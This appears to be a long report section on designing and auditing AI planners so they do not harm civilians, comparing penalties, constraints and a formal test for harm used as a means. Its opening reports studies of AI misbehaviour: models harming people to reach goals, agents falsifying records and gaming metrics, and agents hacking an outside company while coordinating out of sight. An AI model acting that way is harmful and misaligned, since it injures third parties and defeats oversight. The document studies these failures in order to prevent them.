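Training the system to score points raised all three harms by more than 60 per cent, although the score didn't reward harm itself. The penalty removed most of the increase and lowered the score only a little, so penalising harm can help a lot. But the system still did slightly more harm than random choice. Mujtaba and colleagues chose the ten games because they covered a wide range of harms, so the increase might be smaller elsewhere.

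Language models can also sacrifice people's interests to a goal given in words. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models a manager's goal, such as a higher crop yield, and two options: one that reached the goal by harming people, and a safe one that performed worse. A control set used similar dilemmas in which the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects. Models avoided harming people in between 6.86 per cent (Qwen3-8B) and 95.87 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4) of cases. However, Claude Sonnet 4 also usually avoided damaging objects, and chose to reach the goal in only 12.85 per cent of the control cases.

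Telling the models to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters" lowered harm avoidance in all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 56.02 to 0.70 per cent. When Simhi and colleagues separately asked the models which option was more harmful, their ratings broadly matched people's, so ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the choices. But the scenarios were synthetic, and the models couldn't propose a third option.

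The clinical trial case came from a set of 40 scenarios in which a model can run commands on a computer and has a numerical target to meet. Li and colleagues ran each scenario in two versions, one that ordered the model to meet the target and one that only mentioned why the target mattered. Across both versions, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.5 committed violations in 21.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.1.

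The setting mattered too. In two scenarios with almost the same data and tools, the models committed violations in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal. An auditor should therefore test the same objective under several descriptions of the job. Other language models judged these runs, and no human checked their scores. Most of the violations involved falsified records and gamed metrics, which are very different from attacks on civilians.

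In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company with no part in the evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack.

### Why no weight on deaths is enough

A designer who has seen these results might add a penalty for civilian deaths and make it large. In the town example, the objective would then be

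score = chance of success − cost − λ × expected deaths,

where λ is the weight on one expected death. Plan A scores 0.8 − 4λ, plan B scores 0.9 − 3λ, and plan C scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 whatever the weight.

| λ | Plan A (depot) | Plan B (water) | Plan C (encirclement) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
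| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | C |

Plan B's lead over plan A is 0.1 + λ, which is positive at every weight and grows with the weight. Plan B also beats plan C until 0.9 − 3λ falls to 0.5, at a λ of about 0.133. Above that, the planner chooses plan C, so a large enough weight stops it from cutting off the water in this town.

But that depends on plan C. If the objective subtracted 0.3 for the encirclement instead of 0.1, plan C would score 0.3, and λ would have to exceed 0.2. If the commander ruled out encirclement, plan B would beat plan A at any λ. A shorter water cut with the same chance of success and 0.3 expected deaths would beat plan C unless λ exceeded 1.33. If the residents suffered badly enough to drive out the garrison but nobody died, λ would have no effect.

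With a weight of λ, a planner with this objective will accept up to 1/λ expected deaths to turn certain failure into certain success. That is about 7.5 deaths at λ = 0.133 and 100 at λ = 0.01. Stating the weight as a number of deaths makes it easier for a commander to see that it is too small.

Designers of other systems have set such weights badly. Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, including one for a racing game. Seven gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. For each function, the researchers also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked scored equally. In every case, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions,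 and all eight had used trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

A better-chosen weight still can't distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. A fourth plan might destroy a different depot, with a 0.9 chance of success, three expected deaths among the neighbours and no cost. Those deaths would be a side effect, whereas plan B works by making the residents suffer. But the two plans have the same numbers, so any formula that uses only success, deaths and cost must give them the same score.

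Adding more kinds of harm to the score doesn't solve this either. A penalty for each day a resident spends without water would be sensible, and it would move plan B down the list. But if a depot explosion broke a water main and caused just as many days without water as a side effect, it would receive the same penalty.

The designers could give a separate, heavier weight to harm that serves as a means to the goal. They would first need a way to identify this harm, such as the means test. Even then, a large enough gain would outweigh the harm under any finite weight, whereas a constraint can rule it out whatever the gain.

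### A check on the objective

An auditor can test an objective before the planner produces any plans. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a sequence of events that includes undesirable behaviour, making the smallest change that removes the behaviour, and comparing the two scores. If the version with the bad behaviour scores higher, the objective probably has a loophole. To test for civilian harm, the auditor can start with an imagined outcome and increase the harm, while holding fixed the planner's actions and everything else that doesn't depend on the harm. The auditor then checks both the score and the predicted chance of success.

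Suppose that in the model of plan B, the garrison's chance of leaving is 0.9 times the share of residents without water, and expected deaths are three times that share. The auditor raises the share from half to all.

| Share of residents without water | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| All | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

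At the lower weight, the score doubles as the harm doubles, so the objective rewards harm. At the higher weight, the score falls, and an auditor who looked only at the score would find nothing wrong. But the chance of success still rises from 0.45 to 0.90, so the planner can make progress by hurting residents. If someone later lowered the weight or made success more valuable, the planner could again choose the more harmful plan.

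For plan A, the auditor can place more people in the homes near the depot, so that expected deaths rise from four to eight while the chance of success stays at 0.8. The score should then fall by 4λ. If it doesn't change, the objective either leaves out those deaths or covers only the period before they happen.

The auditor must change the harm directly. A larger bomb would probably both kill more people near the depot and be more likely to destroy it, so the objective could appear to reward the deaths when the extra success comes from the larger explosive. Testing several levels of harm also helps, because a proxy such as enemy morale may not change after the first few deaths but may change sharply once most of the town is suffering. Changing a few people's labels from civilian to fighter, and nothing else, tests whether the objective rewards relabelling.

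The auditor only has to enter outcomes and read the results, so the check works even if the supplier keeps the scoring code secret. But its result depends on the model. If the model still uses the shortcut that omits the residents' thirst from the garrison's decision, raising the thirst leaves the chance of success at 0.9, and plan B passes. The auditor has to add the effect of thirst on that decision to the model before relying on the result.

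## Choosing constraints that rule such plans out

Designers can keep the protection of civilians out of the objective and impose it as a constraint. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, write the general form as

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where π is a plan or policy, V is its value for the task, and ρ is a test that π either passes or fails. They keep the two apart because a small change to an objective can cause a large change in behaviour, and because a single score has to convert ethics and task performance into the same unit. What the test costs they call the price of morality, the largest gap in value, over all states, between the best policy and the best one that passes.

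In the town example, a planner that maximises the chance of success minus cost selects plan B (water), which scores 0.9. Ruling out only plan B lowers the best available score by 0.1, because plan A (depot) scores 0.8. Ruling out both A and B lowers it by 0.4, because plan C (encirclement) scores 0.5.

The table below applies several constraints to the town example, where D is the number of civilian deaths. The row with a cap on probability depends on the distribution of D, not just its average, so for that row we assume that plan A kills ten people with probability 0.4 and otherwise nobody, and that plan B kills exactly three.

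| Constraint | Formula | Plans left | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions (strikes on civilian targets) | no step of the plan is on the list | A, B, C | B |
| Forbidden states (a civilian has died) | P(D ≥ 1) = 0 | C | C |
| Budget of 3 expected deaths | E[D] ≤ 3 | B, C | B |
| Budget of 4 expected deaths | E[D] ≤ 4 | A, B, C | B |
| Cap on the probability of five or more deaths | P(D ≥ 5) ≤ 0.1 | B, C | B |
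| Strict priority (fewest deaths, then success) | compare E[D] first, and the score only in a tie | all, in the order C, B, A | C |
| Filter on each step's immediate harm | P(harm at the next step) = 0 | B, C | B |
| No harm as a means | P(goal without the harm) ≥ P(goal with it) | A, C | A |

Only the last constraint removes plan B and keeps plan A available.

### Forbidden actions

An auditor can check a plan against a list of forbidden actions by reading the plan, without trusting any prediction about its effects. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) formalises such a list by giving every action a moral value and rejecting any plan that contains an action with a negative one. These values don't depend on the actions' consequences, so the modeller has to make sure the two agree. A modeller who marks "bomb the waterworks" as bad and "close the valve"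 as neutral has made no formal error, but a plan that cuts off the water by closing the valve then passes the check.

Adding the closing of the valve to the list of forbidden actions helps only a little, because the planner could still cut the power to the pumps or detain the engineers who run them. A longer list also blocks some harmless plans, such as closing the valve for an hour to mend a pipe. The auditor can test a list by taking each forbidden action and searching for a sequence of permitted actions that ends in the same state.

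A designer can instead list what the planner may do. In one version by Svegliato and colleagues, a system may take an action in a given state only if a trusted person did so in a recorded example. This rule would exclude Plan B, provided that nobody in the examples had cut off a town's water. But it can also greatly reduce the value of the system's policy. In simulations of a self-driving car on three trips, using examples of cautious driving reduced that value by 21 to 28 per cent compared with the best unrestricted policy. Adding examples that avoided highways and places full of students increased the loss to between 30 and 94 per cent.

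### Forbidden states

Forbidding a state blocks every route to it, including routes the designers never thought of. Svegliato and colleagues require

T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f,

where T is the probability that the action chosen in s leads to f. If the model is right, the system never enters a forbidden state.

Plan C passes in the town example only because the example assumes it causes no deaths. In a realistic model, an encirclement might carry a one in 100,000 chance that a stray shell kills someone, and a constraint that allows no chance of death would reject it just as it rejects a massacre. Designers who want any plan to pass will probably round small probabilities down to zero, which in effect sets a cap on the probability of harm that nobody wrote down or approved.

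A war may also begin in a forbidden state, because civilians have already died. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) avoids this problem with a constraint named dont-disturb. If a condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every step, but the planner does not have to restore conditions that were already violated. Doing nothing therefore satisfies any set of these constraints. In the town this creates a loophole, because a planner that starts with the valve closed may keep it closed. The auditor can avoid this by comparing each step with the written default instead of the starting state.

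Weld and Etzioni add a weaker constraint, restore, which only requires a condition to hold again at the end of the plan. Like any check on the final state, it misses harm that a later step reverses. They meant restore for tidiness, such as closing drawers, so it gives way when it conflicts with the goal. It would therefore let the water stay off for good if the garrison would not leave otherwise. An auditor should check which of the two constraints protects each thing civilians depend on.

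Their planner also tries to repair a plan before rejecting it. If it has to free disk space without deleting any file that has no backup on tape, it can copy a file to tape and then delete it. It can also prevent the conditions that make an action harmful. A strike on the depot kills people if they are at home, so the planner could add a step that evacuates the nearby homes, and plan A would pass. The matching repair for plan B, sending in water tankers, would keep it from reaching its goal, so the planner has to reject plan B and look for another plan.

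These checks take little compute, since the time for each one grows only with the number of the action's effects times the size of the constraint. But Weld and Etzioni make three assumptions that are false in a war: that the planner has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nobody else changes anything.

### Budgets and caps on probability

A constrained Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, with a limit on some expected total. For civilian deaths D, the constraint is E[D] ≤ d. Svegliato and colleagues use the same form for duties. They give each neglected duty a penalty and require the expected sum of penalties to stay within a tolerance. The constraint is linear, so standard software can solve the problem. On the first of the three driving trips, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 cut the "price of morality"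 from 16.07 to 7.91 per cent.

Like a casualty threshold, a budget can't admit plan A without also admitting plan B. A budget below 3 can still allow plan B, because the best policy in these models may choose between plans at random. With a budget of 2, the planner can pick plan B with probability two-thirds and plan C with probability one-third. This gives 2 expected deaths and a score of about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for plan C alone. Any budget above zero gives plan B some chance of being picked. The auditor should apply the limit to every plan the policy might pick, as well as to the average.

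Planners also tend to use all the harm a limit allows. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts to program a car that could break certain speed rules at most once on average. When the experts stated this limit as a constraint, every resulting policy had exactly one violation. When they edited the reward instead, most policies either broke the limit or were slower than necessary, and the work took an average of 45 minutes rather than 24. A commander who sets a limit of four deaths because he could not defend five should therefore expect plans with four. One remedy is to search again, among plans that score almost as well as the best, for the one that does the least harm.

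Budgets also treat three certain deaths and a one in 1,000 chance of 3,000 deaths as equal. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of k or more deaths, P(D ≥ k) ≤ ε, can rule out the second. But it depends only on whether deaths reach k, so with k at 100 it treats 100 and 100,000 deaths alike and doesn't count 99. Using several caps with different values of k reduces this problem.

Whether a cap excludes plan A or plan B depends on the probability distribution of deaths. The cap in the table excludes plan A. A cap of P(D ≥ 1) ≤ 0.5 would allow plan A and exclude plan B, which seems right, but it would also allow plan B if the plan's three expected deaths came from a 30 per cent chance of ten deaths.

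### Strict priority

A lexicographic ordering compares plans on the most important requirement and moves to the next only if they tie. If deaths come first, the smallest difference in deaths outweighs any difference in success, so plan C would rank below doing nothing if it had a one in a million chance of killing someone. If success comes first, the planner chooses plan B. The planner doesn't choose plan A under either order.

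An ordering can also rank plans by the kinds of wrong they involve instead of the number of deaths. In 2016 Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster built a system of this type, ETHAN, for emergencies in which an aircraft's usual procedures don't apply. As Dennis describes it in the talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, ETHAN ignores the violations two plans share and chooses the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. If those are equally bad, it chooses the plan with fewer violations. In one scenario, ETHAN's aircraft risks hitting a manned aircraft if it continues. If it turns right, it will be damaged and may hit people. ETHAN chooses to turn left, which damages its own aircraft and wrecks airport equipment.

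If the list ranks depriving civilians of water as worse than killing bystanders, this rule selects plan A over plan B, which no ranking by deaths can do. But it counts violations, not the people each one affects, so a strike that kills one bystander may rank the same as one that kills 400. It also requires someone to label each plan with the right violations. If the planner labels closing the valve as routine use of a utility, plan B appears to have no violations.

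The proof that ETHAN works has the same limit, because it verifies how ETHAN chooses between plans but not whether the plans are labeled correctly. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) explains that the researchers replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with every combination of violations. They then used a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of a system, to show that ETHAN chose a plan only if the alternatives were worse by its ranking.

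### Filters at run time

A filter examines each action just before it happens and blocks it if the predicted harm is too high. It suits learned policies, which have no plan to inspect beforehand. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes such a filter as a governor that assesses a system's options and prunes them. Some versions simulate each option together with the likely movements of people nearby. Researchers used a model checker to calculate how often one such robot would rescue a person. The results differed greatly from experimental results, largely because the modelled surroundings differed from the real ones.

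Svegliato and colleagues object that governors check only the next action. This is why Plan B gets through. Sending soldiers to the pumping station harms nobody, and closing the valve harms nobody that day because the town's tanks are still full. Leaving the valve closed isn't an action, so the governor never checks it.

A filter can look further ahead by blocking any step into a state from which harm is unavoidable. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner that learns to recognize such states during its search. Even this would not stop plan B, because harm stays avoidable while someone can still reopen the valve in time. Besides blocking actions, the filter must be able to order the valve reopened before the tanks run dry.

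### Constraining how the goal is reached

Lindner and colleagues describe a principle that allows harm as a side effect but never as a means to the goal. The formula in the table is a simple version of this principle, based on the means test, which plan A passes and plan B fails. Applying the constraint to a large plan requires a reliable way to find harm that serves as a means.

This constraint sets no limit on side effects, so plan A would pass even if it were expected to cause 4,000 deaths. The planner also needs a limit on incidental deaths. It chooses plan A if that limit is 4 and plan C if it is 3. Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter do-no-harm principle, which rejects a plan if leaving out some of its actions would have prevented a harm that exists at the end. This principle also rules out plan A.

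### Harm that slips past a limit

A planner can satisfy a limit on each strike or each plan and still cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent, because harm adds up. Suppose each strike may cause at most three expected deaths. The planner can destroy a depot in two strikes with two expected deaths each, for a total of four. A 1 per cent cap on the chance of a death in each strike allows a 63 per cent chance of at least one death over 100 independent strikes. Total harm can also exceed the limit if the count resets each time the planner makes a new plan. The limit should cover the whole operation, with a running total that carries over from one plan to the next.

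Discounting can weaken a penalty budget too. Svegliato and colleagues define the budget as a limit on the plain sum of penalties, but the linear program that enforces it discounts them. With a factor of 0.9 a day, ten deaths on day 14 count as about 2.3 and fit within a budget of 3. Forbidden states don't have this problem, because the discounted number of visits to a state is zero only if the plan never reaches it.

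An average can hide harm to a small group. If a constraint allows 1,000 residents to go without water for an average of half a day each, a plan can meet it by leaving 50 of them without water for ten days. A separate limit for each district or group prevents this, as long as the groups are small enough and the planner doesn't draw their boundaries.

The planner may also leave the harm to someone else. If the constraint counts only harm done by units on the planner's side, a plan can hand the pumping station to a militia that the model predicts will close the valve. Weld and Etzioni assume that nobody else changes anything, which excludes this case. They suggest naming the people each constraint covers, so that a planner could also have to prevent violations by others, but they warn that such a planner might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects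 due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2020 survey, notes that existing work had studied the effects of a single agent's actions and leaves settings with several agents as an open problem. An audit only needs to count all the civilian harm that the model predicts will result from the plan and would not happen under the default, no matter who causes the harm.

Some planners try to avoid harms that nobody listed. This research usually defines a side effect as an unwanted change that the objective leaves out, which can include the residents' thirst in plan B. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines such effects by how they limit what other agents can do. In one of its test problems, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can no longer enter the places it has crossed. The paper's planner searches for a plan with as few of these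 effects as possible, and different versions preserve facts about the world, other agents' policies or other agents' goals.

In the town example, this method could count residents' loss of access to water as a side effect even if nobody died. But a resident who can still drink from the river may count as able to get water, even though the river makes people ill. The designers would also have to exclude the garrison from the protected agents, since the aim is to limit what it can do. The method also minimises side effects without forbidding any, so the planner would still return plan B if no other plan reached the goal.

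### When no plan is left

Suppose the commander rules out encirclement, bans harm as a means, and allows at most three incidental deaths. The ban excludes plan B and the limit excludes plan A, so no plan is left. Svegliato and colleagues call a system in this position unrealizable and say its developers should reconsider its moral implications. The developers might then give it more options, or adjust the ethical rules if they judge that safe.

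Some rules can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues apply one such rule, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The rule forbids both causing harm and failing to prevent it, so the bystander may neither divert the trolley nor leave it alone. Constraints that cover only the harm a plan causes don't have this problem, because they permit doing nothing.

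If the planner finds no plan that satisfies its constraints, it should report that, not relax a constraint by itself or return the plan that comes closest. ETHAN chooses the least bad option, which makes sense for an aircraft in trouble because it has to come down somewhere, but an army besieging a town can usually wait. The report should include the smallest set of conflicting constraints and the predicted results of waiting, because those also affect civilians. It should also state whether the planner proved that no plan exists or ran out of time. Weld and Etzioni warn that ruling out actions can make a planner search much deeper, or never stop.

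If the planner names the constraints that conflict, a commander may be tempted to drop one. The designers should decide in advance which constraints a commander may change and who must approve the change. The planner could report that a limit of four incidental deaths would allow plan A, and that evacuating the nearby homes might allow it without raising the limit. It should not offer the option of lifting the ban on harming civilians as a means to the goal.

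### Prohibiting or weighing

The law supports a hard prohibition on plan B, because Article 54 contains no exception for a large enough military advantage. Prohibitions also protect against errors in the planner's estimates. A planner that compares thousands of plans tends to pick one whose benefits its model exaggerates, and if it weighs benefits against harm, the exaggerated benefit can seem to justify real deaths. Weld and Etzioni also argue that constraints can reduce computation, because a planner can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and satisfies them, whereas finding the plan with the best balance of harm and benefit may require examining every plan.

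A ban on plans that use harm as a means needs a standard of evidence. If the planner is 2 per cent sure that a plan uses harm this way, someone has to decide whether 2 per cent is enough to reject it, and that decision weighs one risk against another. The best objection to such a ban is therefore that it works well only when the facts are certain, but a designer can set the standard once and apply it whatever the plan promises to achieve.

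Strict rules can block a trivial harm that would prevent a terrible one, which is the case for weighing harms instead. In an example from Dennis's talk, a smart home would not evacuate people during a fire. It assigned a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 each to turning on the lights and making people leave the house. Its rules forbade it to intend any negative consequence, so it could not make people leave, even though that was the only way to get them to safety. Weld and Etzioni concede that their constraints handle trade-offs poorly, including how much harm an agent may do to achieve a goal. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) is more flexible and uses several moral theories to judge the same plan when its outcomes are uncertain. Its test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

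Defenders of prohibitions can reply that the smart home's list of harms was badly drawn up. Under a ban that covered death, injury and the loss of food, water or medical care, it would have let the family out. They can also let people decide on rare exceptions, since a planner that refuses too often mostly wastes its staff's time, while one that makes exceptions too easily gets people killed. That reply is weaker in an emergency, when a refusal can also lead to deaths. The law requires weighing side effects, so the planner needs a way to do it whatever its designers think of prohibitions. If commanders want an exception to the ban on harm as a means, they should write down its conditions in advance and name the person who can invoke it. Otherwise, a planner could make plan B permissible by predicting a catastrophe.

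## Testing whether a plan uses harm as a means

Anyone who bans harm as a means needs a way to find it in a plan with many steps. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect comes from the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas. He argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than that requires. Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, which is typical of later versions, allows an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is good or neutral in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect doesn't produce the good one, and there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad one.

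Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bombers. One bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that the blast will kill nearby residents. The other bombs residents to break the enemy's morale. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of people, under the doctrine the second bomber acts wrongly, while the first may be acting permissibly. Plan A (depot) resembles the attack on the factory, and plan B (water) resembles the attack on morale.

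The doctrine doesn't excuse every side effect. The first bomber still needs a proportionate reason, and on most accounts he must also look for a less harmful way to destroy the factory. A harmful means isn't always wrong either, since a surgeon may amputate a leg to save the patient's life. In a military plan, the nearest equivalent might be forcing residents out of a building that is about to collapse.

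### The formal definition

The most useful formal version of this test for an auditor is by Lindner and colleagues, who wrote it for planners that search an explicit model. A fact is a variable paired with a value, such as "valve = closed". An action has preconditions and effects, and an effect can have its own condition. Outside events have the same form, but they happen automatically at fixed times if their preconditions hold. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Both actions and facts have moral values, and a fact with a negative value is a harm.

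To find out what an effect contributes, the test deletes it and replays the plan from the start. If a later step is no longer possible, the replay skips that step and carries on. Outside events respond to the changed state, so an event that depended on the deleted effect may not happen. The definition of a means is then:

m is a means to e if the goal fact e is true at the end of the plan, and there is some subset of the plan's actions such that, after deleting the effect m from those actions, e is false at the end.

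A plan violates the rule against instrumental harm if any harmful fact in its final state is a means to any part of the goal.

Lindner and colleagues test the rule on the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save five workers from a runaway tram is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. In their model, pushing him has the effect "man = dead on track". When they delete this effect, he stays on the bridge and the tram kills the five, so under the rule his death is a means of saving them.

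They define the full doctrine of double effect by five conditions:

1. No action in the plan has a negative moral value.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
4. No harmful fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The values of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

If a commander asks for a plan to punish a village, the plan would fail the third condition, as long as the modeller has given the punishment a negative value. The fourth condition is the rule against instrumental harm. The fifth is a weak limit on side effects, because the sum includes facts the plan doesn't affect. If 5,000 survivors count as 1 each and 4,000 dead count as −1 each, the total is 1,000 and the plan meets the condition. The auditor therefore still needs a separate limit on side effects.

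### Why the test tries subsets

Deleting the harmful effect from one action at a time can fail to show that a plan uses harm as a means, because another action may have the same effect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that turns on an electric light and also lights a candle so that someone can see an object in the room. Both actions have the effect "room = lit", so deleting it from one leaves the room lit by the other. Only deleting it from both shows that the light is a means to seeing the object. Similarly, a plan might close two pumping stations when closing either one would have caused enough suffering to drive out the garrison.

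Always deleting every occurrence doesn't work either. The paper's other example is a button that toggles a light. A plan that presses it twice leaves the light as it was at the start. Deleting both presses gives the same final state, but deleting one changes it. The definition therefore covers every subset of occurrences.

The test still deletes only one kind of fact at a time. Suppose a plan cuts off both water and heating in winter, and either hardship alone would make the garrison leave. If the model records both hardships as "residents = suffering", the test deletes both together and identifies the suffering as a means. If the model records thirst and cold as separate facts, deleting one leaves the other, which is still enough to make the garrison leave. Neither counts as a means, so the plan passes. The auditor can fix this by also deleting combinations of different harms.

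A plan could also cut off the water while offering the garrison safe passage, when the offer alone would have been enough. The residents' thirst is then not a means to the goal, because the plan works without it. But they still suffer needlessly, so the auditor should replay the plan without closing the valve and, if it still reaches the goal, send it back with that step removed.

### Plans A and B under the test

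The definition has no probabilities, so suppose for now that both plans are certain to work.

| | Plan A (depot) | Plan B (water) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Bomb the depot | Close the valve |
| Effects of the action | Depot = destroyed, neighbours = dead | Water = off, residents = suffering |
| Outside event | The garrison leaves if the depot is destroyed | The garrison leaves if the residents are suffering |
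| Effect the test deletes | Neighbours = dead | Residents = suffering |
| Garrison at the end of the replay | Gone | Still there |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Each plan has only one action with a harmful effect, so one replay is enough. The test also gives the auditor a result to show a commander. For plan B, this is a run of the model in which the valve is closed but the residents remain well, and the garrison stays.

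### How the model decides the result

The same plan can pass or fail depending on how someone models it. The table shows five versions of the test on plan B.

| Model of plan B | Facts marked as harm | Effects the test can delete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the valve directly makes residents suffer | Suffering | Those of the plan's actions | Fails |
| Closing the valve stops the water, and an outside event then makes residents suffer | Suffering | Those of the plan's actions | Passes |
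| As in the row above | Suffering and loss of water | Those of the plan's actions | Fails |
| As in the row above | Suffering | Those of actions and outside events | Fails |
| As in the row above, but residents later die, and one variable changes from "suffering" to "dead" | Suffering and death | Those of actions and outside events | Passes |

In the second row, the suffering isn't an effect of any action in the plan. The definition deletes effects only from those actions, so there is nothing to delete. A modeller could easily write plan B this way, since thirst follows by itself once the tanks are empty.

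The trolley model of Lindner and colleagues has the same gap. When a bystander diverts the tram in their model, the death on the side track is an effect of the tram's advance, not of pulling the lever. The test passes the plan, as they intend. But if the side track curved back towards the five workers, so that the tram would stop only by hitting the one man, the plan would depend on hitting him and the test would still pass it.

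Marking the loss of water as a harm corrects the result for plan B, because closing the valve causes that loss, but this approach requires the modeller to think of every such intermediate step. A more general fix is to let the test delete the effects of outside events too. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues gave a preliminary definition that covered outside events, although their formal definition there also refers only to actions in the plan.

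As a limit on this repair, the auditor should not delete any effect of an outside event that also occurs under the written default. Suppose an epidemic is already spreading through the town and will make the garrison leave whatever anyone does. Deleting the illness would make the garrison stay, so even a plan that did nothing would fail. Harm that the plan's own actions cause should still count, even if something else would have caused it later. Lindner and colleagues construct an abstract case of this kind, and their definition classifies the harm as a means even though it would have happened without the action.

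The rule in the last row of the table misses plan B for a different reason. It checks only for harm in the final state, and by then the residents are dead, so the variable's value is no longer "suffering". Deleting the deaths doesn't undo the garrison's departure, because the garrison left when the residents were thirsty. The test never deletes that thirst, so a plan that restored the water after the garrison left would also pass.

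Lindner and colleagues suggest recording harm with facts that stay true once any harm has happened, like the permanent markers an auditor already needs in the model. Deleting only these markers isn't enough for the means test. The garrison reacts to the residents' thirst and not to the marker that records it, so it still reacts when the marker is deleted, and plan B still passes. The test should delete every harmful fact that becomes true at any point in the plan, even if it later becomes false.

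This makes the choice of which facts to mark as harm more important. A plan to close the valve for an hour to mend a pipe needs the water to be off, so it now fails the test if any loss of water counts as harm. It would be better to mark only a loss of water that lasts long enough to make people suffer.

### The cost of checking every subset

If an effect occurs *k* times in a plan, the test has 2*ᵏ* subsets of occurrences to consider. Twenty occurrences, such as closing valves in twenty districts, give 1,048,576 subsets. If each replay takes a millisecond, checking them all would take about 17 minutes. Thirty occurrences would take about 12 days.

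Lindner and colleagues prove that the check is co-NP-complete. One replay is enough to prove that a plan fails, but no known method can always confirm quickly that a plan passes. Checking a plan against the full doctrine of double effect is also co-NP-complete, although the doctrine's other four conditions are easy to check.

Many military plans will have a simpler structure, in which additional suffering never makes the garrison more likely to stay. The auditor can then delete every occurrence of suffering at once and replay the plan a single time. If the garrison still leaves, it would also leave after any smaller deletion, because more suffering would remain.

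This shortcut can miss harm used as a means when more suffering sometimes helps the plan and sometimes hinders it. Suppose a plan cuts off three districts. The garrison leaves if at least two districts suffer or if none do, but stays to help if exactly one does. If the auditor deletes all three occurrences of suffering, or any one of them, the garrison still leaves. Only deleting two makes it stay, which shows that the suffering matters. Because the plan would also have worked without any harm, the auditor should also ask why it cuts off the districts at all.

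In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) measured how long it takes to check the do-no-harm principle, a check that leaves out actions instead of deleting effects. He used puzzles in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares and can run over a cat or leave a crate in front of a train. A plan of 22 actions has 4,194,304 partial plans. When he ran the full check on every intermediate plan, it timed out after an hour on the two harder puzzles.

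When the search stopped as soon as a partial plan avoided the harm, the time on one of those puzzles fell to about a quarter of a second. On the other, an unavoidable train crash put a harm in nearly every state, and the search still ran out of time. An auditor can use the same shortcut for the means test, but it finds only one harmful means, and confirming that a plan passes still takes the whole search.

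Checking only finished plans solved both puzzles and took about 14 minutes on the harder one. With one search setting, the planner rejected more than 4,600 finished plans before it found one that passed. This was feasible because the check first tried doing nothing, which avoided the harm in most of the bad plans. For the means test, the closest equivalent is to delete all the harm first. Benninger also guided the search by counting harmful facts, regardless of what caused them. This was slightly faster, but counting doesn't show whether harm is a means or a side effect, so each finished plan still had to pass the full check.

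He also found that how someone writes an action can make the check miss an alternative. In one puzzle, each move specified its starting square. When the check left out the first move, the player was no longer on the starting square for the second, so the replay skipped that move too and missed a way to avoid the crash. Writing the move as "go right from wherever you are" solved this, but increased the time needed to prepare the model from 0.07 seconds to about 33.

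Skipped steps can cause false alarms in the means test. Suppose plan A includes a step in which lorries take the wounded to the south gate, and the goal requires the lorries to be there. If nobody is wounded, that step can't happen, the lorries stay where they are, and the test counts the wounds as a means. The modeller should write the step so that the lorries can drive there empty. The planner should not make a new plan during the replay, because it could replace plan B with encirclement, and plan B would then pass the test.

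### Other ways to formalise double effect

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) express the doctrine in a logic that can represent what agents believe and intend. They formalise several versions of increasing strength and apply them to scenarios that researchers have used to test human moral judgment. Their framework can guide the design of a new system or check an existing one, including a neural network, if the system exposes a few parameters of its model.

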